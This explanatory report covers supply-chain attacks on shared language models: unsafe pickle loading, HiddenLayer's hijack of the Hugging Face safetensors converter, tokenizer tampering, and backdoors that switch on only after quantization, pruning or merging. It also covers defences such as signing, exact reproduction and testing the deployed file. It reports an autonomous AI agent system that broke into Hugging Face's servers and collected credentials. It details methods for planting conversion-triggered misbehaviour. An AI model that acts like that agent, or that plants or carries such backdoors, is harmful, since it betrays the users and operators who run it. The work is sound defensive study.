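Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous instructions, but scanning is not reliable. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on the site that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. According to *nullifAI*, a case report from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, even a broken pickle file can run code. The loader follows the instructions in order, so it may reach the malicious ones before the break. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the disclosure, and the scanner can now recognise threats in broken files.

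Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file that consists of raw numbers and a short header listing the contents. The file contains no instructions for a loader to run.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (2026) found 9,544 files that used pickle in popular, recently created Hugging Face repositories (online folders, each usually holding one model). Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of them, rating 5,840 as safe and 21 as unsafe, and marking the other 2,998 with "caution". Many owners who convert a model also keep the pickle version for older software. *PickleBall* (2025) counted 1.70 billion monthly downloads from repositories that offered both formats.

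Converting an old model to safetensors protects everyone who later downloads that version, but the conversion program first has to read the weights from the original pickle file. If it uses the ordinary loader, it also runs any code in the file, which puts the computer doing the conversion at risk.

### The warning in 2023

The security firm Trail of Bits had pointed out this danger before anyone demonstrated it. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired the firm to audit safetensors before the format became a default. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) found no high-severity flaws. One medium-severity flaw let an attacker add data to the end of a file, so that two programs could read the same file as two different models. Hugging Face fixed this by making the library reject such files.

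Another of the ten findings was that the conversion script loaded pickle files without restrictions. Dahlgren and colleagues did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers, so they left the severity undetermined. They recommended that Hugging Face add a warning in the short term and, in the long term, either load only the weights or remove the script.

Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and the auditors marked the finding as resolved. The warning can help someone who runs the script on their own computer, but nobody reads it when a hosted service runs the conversion. In the published script's prompt, Hugging Face even suggests that people who don't trust a file use the hosted converter instead, which moves the risk from one person's computer to a service that many people share.

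### From a crafted model to a trusted bot

Anyone could ask the hosted converter to convert a public model by entering the name of its repository, even if they did not own that repository. The service downloaded the model and converted it. An official account called SFconvertbot then opened a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner could accept or reject.

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described how an attacker could take over this service by submitting a crafted model. The attack depended on three conditions: the service opened files from strangers, it kept the bot's credentials within reach of the program that opened those files, and owners readily accepted what the bot proposed. The researchers tested some of these conditions and inferred the rest.

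| Link in the chain | What HiddenLayer showed | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted model runs code in the converter | The live service ran the researchers' code, contacted their server and still opened a pull request in their own test repository | – |
| The code can take the bot's credentials | The published script read the bot's access token from a place that the code could also read, and the code could send data out | That an attacker could steal the token; the researchers did not take it |
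| The attacker can pose as the bot | Nothing directly | That the stolen token would allow pull requests to any repository |
| Owners accept the changes | Owners, including Google and Microsoft, had accepted genuine pull requests from the bot | That they would also accept malicious ones |
| The code stays and alters other people's models | Changes persisted in an imitation of the service that the researchers built | That the same would happen in the live service |

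The researchers made their first attempt on their own copy of the converter, where a check on file size stopped it. But their code ran before the check and in the same program, so they could use it to disable the check. The check would have been little use against a backdoor anyway, because changing the values of the weights does not change the size of the file.

The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and its Hugging Face profile page later listed 51,307. These figures measure how widely people used the service, not how many models an attacker altered. HiddenLayer also looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft. Those that had accepted a change from the bot were downloaded 16.3 million times in total in the previous month. One Google image model accounted for 3.8 million of those downloads, and the researchers found no sign of tampering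 in it.

Owners had little reason to be suspicious. The pull requests came from an official account, with a message describing the new file as equivalent to the old one but free of code. An attacker posing as the bot could have copied this message. Owners also can't judge a change to the weights by reading it, as they might a change to a program.

Some users could receive a converted file before the model's owner had accepted it. SemanticDiff's *Make using safetensors files automated* reproduces a description of a change to Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. If a user asked for a safetensors file and the repository had none, the library would use one from an open pull request. If no open pull request contained one, the library would ask the service to convert the model and wait for the result. An owner who ignored or distrusted the bot therefore could not fully protect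 the model's users.

HiddenLayer sells AI security products, including the kind of model scanning its report recommends. Its press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, overstates the evidence, because the demonstration affected no users, although an attacker who completed the chain could have reached millions. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) more cautiously called the hijack "hypothetically possible". The central weakness is not in doubt, however, because Trail of Bits had independently found the same unsafe loading.

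### What has changed since

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing to give it time to shut down the service or add safeguards. Hugging Face does not seem to have published a reply. The service was still running in March 2026, but by then Hugging Face's script used PyTorch's restricted loader, as Trail of Bits had recommended. This loader rebuilds grids of numbers and a few other simple kinds of data, and blocks other instructions.

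The script also reloads the new file and stops if any of the weights differ from the original. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it runs in the same job as the conversion, so an attacker who found a way around the restricted loader could disable it, just as HiddenLayer disabled the size check.

Later in 2024, Hugging Face disclosed a leak of secrets from Spaces, the hosting system on which the converter runs. SC Media reports that the company then added a key management service and planned to replace its broad access tokens with ones that have narrower permissions. SC Media does not link the leak to the converter.

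An attack in July 2026 showed that an attacker who can run code on a service can realistically go on to take credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets for the site. The attacker, an autonomous AI agent system, then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI later identified its own models as the source, and that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The attack did not go through the converter, but like HiddenLayer's demonstration, it began when a service automatically opened a stranger's file. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

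### How to build a safer converter

Restricted loading removes the easiest way to attack the service, but the loader itself can have flaws. A careful operator would therefore design the service so that a hijacked job can do little harm.

Each conversion should run in a fresh environment that the service deletes afterwards. Hugging Face already ran the converter in a sandbox, which mostly protected the company's own systems. It did not protect customers from one another, because successive conversions seem to have shared the sandbox. With separate environments, a malicious file could affect only its own conversion. The attacker would gain almost nothing, since they could already upload bad weights to their own repository.

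The program that opens the pickle file should also have no credentials and no internet access. A second program could hold the bot's token and upload the result without opening that file. If the token worked for only one repository and expired within minutes, a thief could do much less with it. In the March 2026 script, the program that opens the file still holds an access token, so this separation seems to be missing.

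OWASP's list of risks for language model applications also recommends monitoring shared services for abuse, for example with a scanner for SFconvertbot's pull requests.

### Repeating the conversion

A model's owner can check the converted file without relying on the service's security by converting the original again on a separate computer, with a safe loader, and comparing the two results. If only the format was meant to change, even one different weight is a reason to reject the file. The comparison has to match weights by name, because a converter that hasn't been tampered with may still leave out duplicate copies or store the weights in a different order.

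Checking a sample of the weights is much less reliable than comparing both files in full. Suppose an attacker has changed 10 of a model's 10,000 blocks of weights. Someone who compares 100 random blocks has only about a 10% chance of finding a change, and would need to compare about 2,600 to have a 95% chance. A full comparison is simple, so there is little reason to take this risk.

Repeating a conversion is harder when it also lowers the precision (quantisation). Programs that run language models on personal computers often use quantised files in the GGUF format. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and be sure of getting an identical file. By comparison, outsiders can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian,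 a version of Linux, and get identical files.

Part of the difficulty comes from rounding differences. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.27 − 1.56. If it rounds the product first, it gets 1.56 − 1.56 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.5621 − 1.56 = 0.0021. Whether the product is rounded first depends on the processor and compiler settings. The quantiser uses such calculations to choose how to round whole blocks of weights, so a tiny difference can change the finished file.

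Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that described their methods. They could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format from the published descriptions alone. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each part, seven of the eight files matched perfectly on one type of processor and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave the same result on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

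An alternative is to accept small differences, but tampering could hide among them. In Liu and Tsai's tests, evenly spread changes to up to 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million in a model with 8 billion, could pass as ordinary rounding differences. A targeted change to the word embeddings also escaped their statistical test. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend relying on exact reproduction.

### Hashes, signatures and component lists

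Someone who downloads a model may not have the original file or the time to convert it again, but they can still check whether their copy has changed since the publisher released it. They can do this by comparing its hash with the one the publisher posted. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and changing even one weight gives a completely different hash. But an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it too.

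A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot make a valid signature for a different file.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking signatures every time a model changes hands or goes into use, including when it becomes an input to another model, which would cover merging. Eoin Wickens, one of the researchers behind the converter hijack, co-leads the project.

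A formal specification followed in June. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the publisher lists every file in the package with its hash, then signs the whole list. The files can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets.

Publishers may sign models with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the service confirms a developer's identity and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service also records the signature in a log, so a company can notice if an insider releases a model in its name.

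NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the system to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to HiddenLayer, Google was working on a prototype later that year. But when a publisher signs only the original weights, the signature does not cover a quantised copy that somebody else makes, and Liu and Tsai point out that many people run such copies.

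A component list, often called a bill of materials, records what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and adapters. If an adapter turns out to be malicious, an operator can use these lists to find every merged model that contains it. OWASP recommended signed lists in 2025 but described AI versions as an emerging area.

These lists depend on people filling them in honestly. In an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif notes that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, describe a model's history but do not cryptographically verify it. Some quantisers use sample text, called calibration data, to decide which weights to round most carefully. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined requires a record of which calibration data went into a given file.

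### Why the signature has to cover every file

A language model works with numbers, so a tokenizer turns text into numbered tokens and the model's output back into text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, May 2026), a HiddenLayer report, showed that an attacker can change what a model appears to write by editing only the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Suppose token 57 stands for "left" and an attacker changes its text to "right". The weights don't change, and the model still chooses token 57 whenever it should say "left". But the user now reads "right", and any software that acts on the output receives the wrong instruction.

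Divyanshu tested this on a model that could use software tools. Changing the text of a single token was enough to send web requests through another server, replace a harmless command with a destructive one, or add a hidden action to each request. In one demonstration, the hidden action sent out passwords and access keys while the user's original request worked normally. The command replacement was easier to notice, because the model named the destructive command in its reply.

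The attack works with the common formats safetensors, GGUF and ONNX. It survives fine-tuning because fine-tuning does not rebuild the vocabulary. Comparing weights after a conversion would not reveal the attack. ControlPlane, a security consultancy, reported that no public scanner could detect this kind of tampering at the time.

Tokenizer files are plain text, as NVIDIA noted in an earlier warning, so they are easy to edit but also easy to compare with a trusted copy, if the user has one. A signature that covers the whole package lets the user detect edits without a second copy, while a signature on the weights alone would remain valid after the attack.

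Configuration files can also be dangerous. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports a flaw that let a model's configuration file run code on the user's computer, even when the user had turned on the setting meant to block code from model repositories. A package can therefore be unsafe to load even if its safetensors weights are safe.

### What a valid signature proves

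A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or account signed the files, and that nobody has changed them since. The receiver still has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can open an account with a similar name and use it to validly sign a malicious model. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, warns against trusting a model by its name alone.

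The signature does not show how the signer made the files or how the model behaves. If an attacker hijacks a converter that signs its own output, the altered model gets a genuine signature. The table shows how two checks would perform against different kinds of tampering. It assumes that the signature covers every file and that the person repeating the conversion has the true original.

| What happened | Checking the signature | Repeating the conversion and comparing weights |
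|---|---|---|
| Someone changed the converted weights after signing | Finds the change | Finds the change |
| Someone changed only the tokenizer after signing | Finds the change | Misses it |
| A hijacked converter changed the weights before signing them | Misses it | Finds the change |
| The original model already had a backdoor | Misses it | Misses it |

Liu and Tsai propose combining the two checks. Whoever converts a model would sign a list of everything that determines the result, including the original weights, the settings, the calibration data and the software environment. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare the files. This would expose a converter that secretly changed the weights, and the signature would identify who was responsible.

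Reproducing a conversion exactly would not expose a backdoor that the model's author planted beforehand, because an honest converter would carry the backdoor over. Finding it would still require the behavioural tests and other screening methods described earlier. Exact reproduction also can't rule out harm that an honest conversion causes by itself.

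## Can a correct conversion switch on hidden behaviour?

A correct conversion can switch on hidden behaviour if the model's author has prepared the model for it. In this kind of attack, the author is the attacker and the converter is honest. The published model behaves well until a user lowers its precision or removes some of its weights to fit it on cheaper hardware. The conversion itself triggers the hidden behaviour, so the user's prompts can be ordinary.

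### How a harmless model can round to a harmful one

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. If the allowed values include 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Two models that differ at full precision can therefore become identical after quantization.

An attacker can exploit this by training a malicious model and working out, for each weight, the range of values that quantization rounds to the same number. The attacker then trains the model to behave well again while keeping every weight within its range. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the malicious model, and good behaviour needs it to be at least 0.33. The attacker publishes the model with that weight set to 0.34, and quantization rounds it back to 0.3. Changing one weight this way has little effect, but changes across billions of weights can together restore the malicious behaviour.

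*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to demonstrate this attack on large language models, after others had attacked small image classifiers. The attack targeted three simple 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which round each weight by a fixed rule. Before the attack, the programming model StarCoder 3B wrote secure code in 70.5% of tests. The attacked version did so in 82.6% of tests at full precision, which looked like an improvement, but in only 2.8% after 8-bit quantization. Another attacked model, Gemma 2B, named a fast-food chain in 0.13% of its answers at full precision and in up to 74.7% after quantization.

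The attack works better when the intervals are wide. These formats base the distance between allowed values on the largest weight in each block, so models with many large weights have wider intervals. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* describes a later attack on simple formats that is designed to persist even if the user fine-tunes the model afterwards.

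### The attack on GGUF files

The most popular formats are more complex. GGUF files usually use a family of formats called k-quants, which seemed harder to attack because they have no fixed rule for rounding a weight. The converter searches for the scale and offset that give the smallest error across a small block of weights, so changing one weight can change how its neighbours round. The attacker therefore can't calculate the exact intervals within which each weight can change without rounding differently.

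Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate intervals are enough. They let each weight move only towards its rounded value. A weight of 0.34 that rounds to 0.3, for example, may move anywhere between those values, which usually leaves the rounding unchanged. For attacks on several formats at once, they widened some of these intervals.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. The researchers trained a separate model for each aim, and each model had to work in nine k-quant formats.

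| Version | Secure code | Answers naming the fast-food chain | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked, full precision | 71.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attacked, full precision | 100 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Attacked, in the nine formats | 11–44 | 24–86 | 21–32 |

In a separate test on four smaller models, harmful requests succeeded 0% to 15% of the time at full precision and 75% to 94% of the time after conversion to a 4-bit k-quant. K-quant files often come from volunteers who convert popular models and upload the results, so a volunteer could spread the attack without knowing it.

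The method worked less well on GPTQ, a format that uses sample text to reduce rounding errors, where the attacked model named the chain in only 1.1% of answers. *Widening the Gap*, from the same research group at ETH Zurich, later overcame this by planting a few very large weights, or outliers. Suppose a format has seven allowed values above zero and the largest weight in a block is 0.7. The allowed values are then 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3. If the attacker adds a weight of 7.0 to the block, the allowed values are 1.0 apart and 0.34 rounds to zero. This attack works on GPTQ, on a similar format called AWQ, and on GGUF formats that use sample text.

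### Hiding the repair in weights that pruning removes

Pruning makes a model smaller by setting its least important weights to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues attacked the three pruning methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The attacker trains harmful behaviour into weights that pruning will probably keep, then cancels it using weights that pruning will probably remove.

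Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when the total effect of certain weights is above zero. The attacker gives a few important weights a combined effect of −3 and makes 100 unimportant ones add 0.04 each. The total is +1, so the model refuses. Pruning removes the 100 unimportant weights, which leaves a total of −3, so the model complies.

The three methods rank weights differently, but their rankings are similar enough for one prediction to work for all three. In most tests, the user's pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that held the repair. Three attacked models gave harmful answers to between 2% and 9% of harmful requests before pruning, and to between 81% and 93% after pruning with Wanda removed half their weights.

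Another method, SparseGPT, adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes, and this sometimes weakened the attack. When it removed two of every four weights from Llama 3.1 8B, the attacked model answered 19.3% of harmful requests. An unattacked model pruned the same way answered 18.7%, so the attack had almost no effect here.

### One model for many conversions

All of these attacks target a single kind of conversion, and the attacker can't know which one a user will choose. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, trained models to misbehave after any of 13 conversions, including merging. Instead of running the real conversions during training, which would be slow and would cover only a few of the settings users might choose, they approximated each family of conversions with a cheap, usually random change to the weights:

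- For quantization, they add random noise in proportion to the typical size of a layer's weights.
- For pruning of individual weights, they set a random share of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest.
- For pruning of whole layers, they leave out one or two layers at random.
- For merging, they shrink the model's task vector by a random factor and add noise to represent the other model.

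If δ is one of these changes and λ sets its importance, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

L(good, θ) + Σ λ · L(bad, θ + δ)

The first term is low when the published model behaves well, and the other terms are low when the changed versions misbehave. New random changes are applied throughout training, so the model learns to misbehave under many variations of each conversion.

Zhan and colleagues attacked four models with three aims: making them comply with harmful requests, name a fast-food chain, and answer in Chinese when the prompt contains a trigger. With 13 conversions, this gave 156 combinations of model, aim and conversion. The attack success rate (ASR) was at least 20% in 137 of them.

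The table summarises the 12 results for each conversion, in percent. NF4 and FP4 are simple 4-bit formats.

| Conversion | Lowest ASR | Median ASR | Highest ASR | Results below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 71 | 90 | 98 | 0 |
| FP4 | 89 | 96 | 98 | 0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 17 | 85 | 98 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 28 | 53 | 96 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4-bit k-quant | 10 | 46 | 95 | 2 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | 90 | 96 | 99 | 0 |
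| Pruning with Wanda | 9 | 49 | 94 | 1 |
| Pruning with SparseGPT | 15 | 39 | 83 | 2 |
| Removing layers with ShortGPT | 4 | 37 | 95 | 5 |
| Removing layers with LaCo | 0 | 24 | 81 | 5 |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 90 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Merging with TIES | 1 | 95 | 98 | 1 |
| Merging with DARE | 11 | 81 | 99 | 2 |

The 20% threshold is low, but most results were far above it. The median of all 156 results was 83%, and 66 were at least 90%. More than half of the failures came from removing whole layers, which changes a model drastically and in ways that are hard to predict.

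The significance of a 20% success rate depends on the attack's aim. An unattacked model almost never names the chain or answers English questions in Chinese, so even 20% is clear evidence of an attack. The same rate of harmful compliance is weaker evidence, because compression can weaken a model's refusals without any attack. In the 2025 pruning tests, unattacked models gave harmful answers to as many as 29.3% of harmful requests after half of their weights were removed, but always to less than 10% when 20% of the weights were removed, as in the All-in-One tests. Zhan and colleagues also used a looser standard, counting any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Their main results compare the attacked models with unattacked ones before conversion, but a comparison after conversion would have been more informative.

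Another weakness of the attack is that some of the published models were noticeably worse than the originals. The Llama model with the Chinese backdoor scored 47.6% on a programming test, compared with 63.4% for the unattacked model. Conversions that change the model only slightly may also fail to switch on the behaviour. In tests with one Llama model, the ASR was only 3% with 8-bit GPTQ and 2% when Wanda removed a tenth of the weights. Starting from a model with planted outliers raised the ASR for 8-bit GPTQ to 20%, but lowered it for task arithmetic from 100% to 43%.

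### Dilution makes this attack stronger

The All-in-One attack worked better when the malicious model made up less of the merge, unlike SMOKE, the merge-activated backdoor described earlier, which mostly failed when its share fell to a quarter. When two models were merged by task arithmetic, All-in-One succeeded 100% of the time with the malicious model's share at 20% or 40%, 77% at 60%, and 61% at 80%. The attack weakens at larger shares because the merged model is then closer to the published malicious model, which behaves well.

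These figures come from one Llama model that named the fast-food chain. The attack also worked at least 90% of the time when Zhan and colleagues merged that model with each of four models from other developers. They did not test merges of many models, where the malicious model's share could fall below the range used in training.

The hidden behaviour also appeared after changes that the training had not simulated. Zhan and colleagues tried six other compression methods. Five activated the behaviour at least 96% of the time, and the sixth did so only 15% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes activated it too. After 100 steps of training on Wikipedia text, the Llama model named the chain in 71% of its answers, but training on programming examples did not activate that behaviour at any reported checkpoint.

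### Testing the file that will run

A conversion can change a model's behaviour, so the simplest defence is to run safety tests on the exact file that will be deployed. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues recommended testing quantized models.

Two files in the same format can behave differently, so a user has to test the exact file they plan to use. When Zhan and colleagues converted one attacked model to 4-bit GPTQ, it named the chain in 16% of its answers when the conversion used one set of sample text and in 95% when it used another. The user has to repeat the test if they fine-tune the file or compress it again.

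Testing nine GGUF files with 300 prompts each takes 2,700 answers, or 90 minutes at two seconds per answer. If the harmful behaviour appears in 20% of answers, 20 suitable prompts have a 99% chance of revealing it at least once. When testing for harmful compliance, the tester should also convert a trusted model in the same way to see how much the compression alone weakens refusals.

An attacker who expects the deployed file to be tested can make the hidden behaviour depend on a trigger as well as the conversion. *All-in-One* demonstrates this with a backdoor that makes the model answer in Chinese. In 48 of its 52 combinations of model and conversion, the converted model answered in Chinese at most 3% of the time without the trigger. Llama converted to NF4 format did so 95% of the time with the trigger and 0% without it. Testing the deployed file therefore catches behaviour that the conversion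 switches on by itself, but it can still miss a backdoor that also needs a trigger.

### Adding noise and repairing rounding errors

A user can also disrupt the attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization. In the first example, a weight of 0.34 rounds to 0.3, but it is only 0.01 below 0.35, the point where rounding switches to 0.4. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 pushes it past that point about 31% of the time. Many such changes can stop the quantized model from behaving maliciously.

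Adding noise takes almost no computing power, but the right amount is hard to find. In the 2024 tests on the model Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after quantization from 18.5% to 97.5% without making the model worse at programming. A tenth of that noise raised that share only to 32.6%, while ten times as much cut the programming score from 43.6% to 13.8%. In the GGUF tests, the best amount differed from model to model. Egashira and colleagues found it by measuring how well each amount stopped a known attack, which users can't do if they don't know what the attack does.

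The outliers in *Widening the Gap* make the attack resistant to noise, although it was not designed to be. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) found that noise reduced its attack success rate only from 68.2% to 58.7%, while the same amount nearly eliminated three older attacks. Nobody seems to have tested noise against All-in-One. That attack's training uses random noise to represent quantization, so adding noise could conceivably activate the harmful behaviour instead of removing it.

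*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) proposes moving every weight away from its rounded value before quantizing. With a 30% correction, a weight of 0.34, which would otherwise round down by 0.04, rises by 0.012 to 0.352 and rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.31 rises only to 0.313 and still rounds to 0.3, so the correction mainly changes how weights near a boundary round. In tests by Seo and colleagues, the correction stopped the older attacks but left the outlier attack at 65.6%. It also lowered scores on the general knowledge test MMLU by about 5 to 11 percentage points.

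Seo and colleagues' own method, ReQOR, gives each layer of the quantized model some harmless inputs and compares its outputs with those of the full-precision layer. It then stores a correction for the largest differences in a small adapter. This cut the ASR of the outlier attack to 6.9% and added about 3% to the memory the models needed. A larger correction cut the ASR to 0.3% but raised memory use from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, losing much of the memory saved by quantization. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test ReQOR against an attacker who prepares for it, for example by keeping the differences small on harmless inputs. They also tested ReQOR only on quantization.

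Pruning needs different repairs. Pruning methods that use sample text can be given harmful requests paired with refusals. With SparseGPT, this reduced the ASR on Qwen 2.5 7B from 86.7% to 3.7%, but lowered average benchmark scores by about three points. With Wanda, the ASR was still 90.3%. Briefly fine-tuning the pruned model on refusals brought the ASR close to zero, but only because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

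Quantization can also damage a backdoor that was not designed to survive it. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the attacker's output disappeared in every recorded test with crude 4-bit rounding, although only three of the six models had produced it exactly before rounding. The paper warns that this result does not show that quantization protects against attackers who plan for it.

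### Having the platform test converted versions

Egashira and colleagues also suggested that sites such as Hugging Face convert each uploaded model to common formats and test the results. In 2024, they found that popular sharing sites did no such testing. Testing by the site would spare thousands of users from repeating the same work. The site could publish each result with the hash of the tested file, so that users could check that they have the same file.

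Based on the earlier figures, covering nine formats would take the site about 90 minutes of computing per model. The site cannot cover everything users might do, because they can also choose the sample text, the amount of pruning and the models to merge.

The research on these attacks hasn't tested such a system against an attacker who expects it, but some of the *All-in-One* results suggest how that attacker might respond. When Zhan and colleagues targeted only merging in training, the model named the chain in every answer after a merge and in none after the one quantization method and two pruning methods they tried. If a site tested only quantized versions, an attacker could leave quantization out of the training and target conversions the site didn't test.
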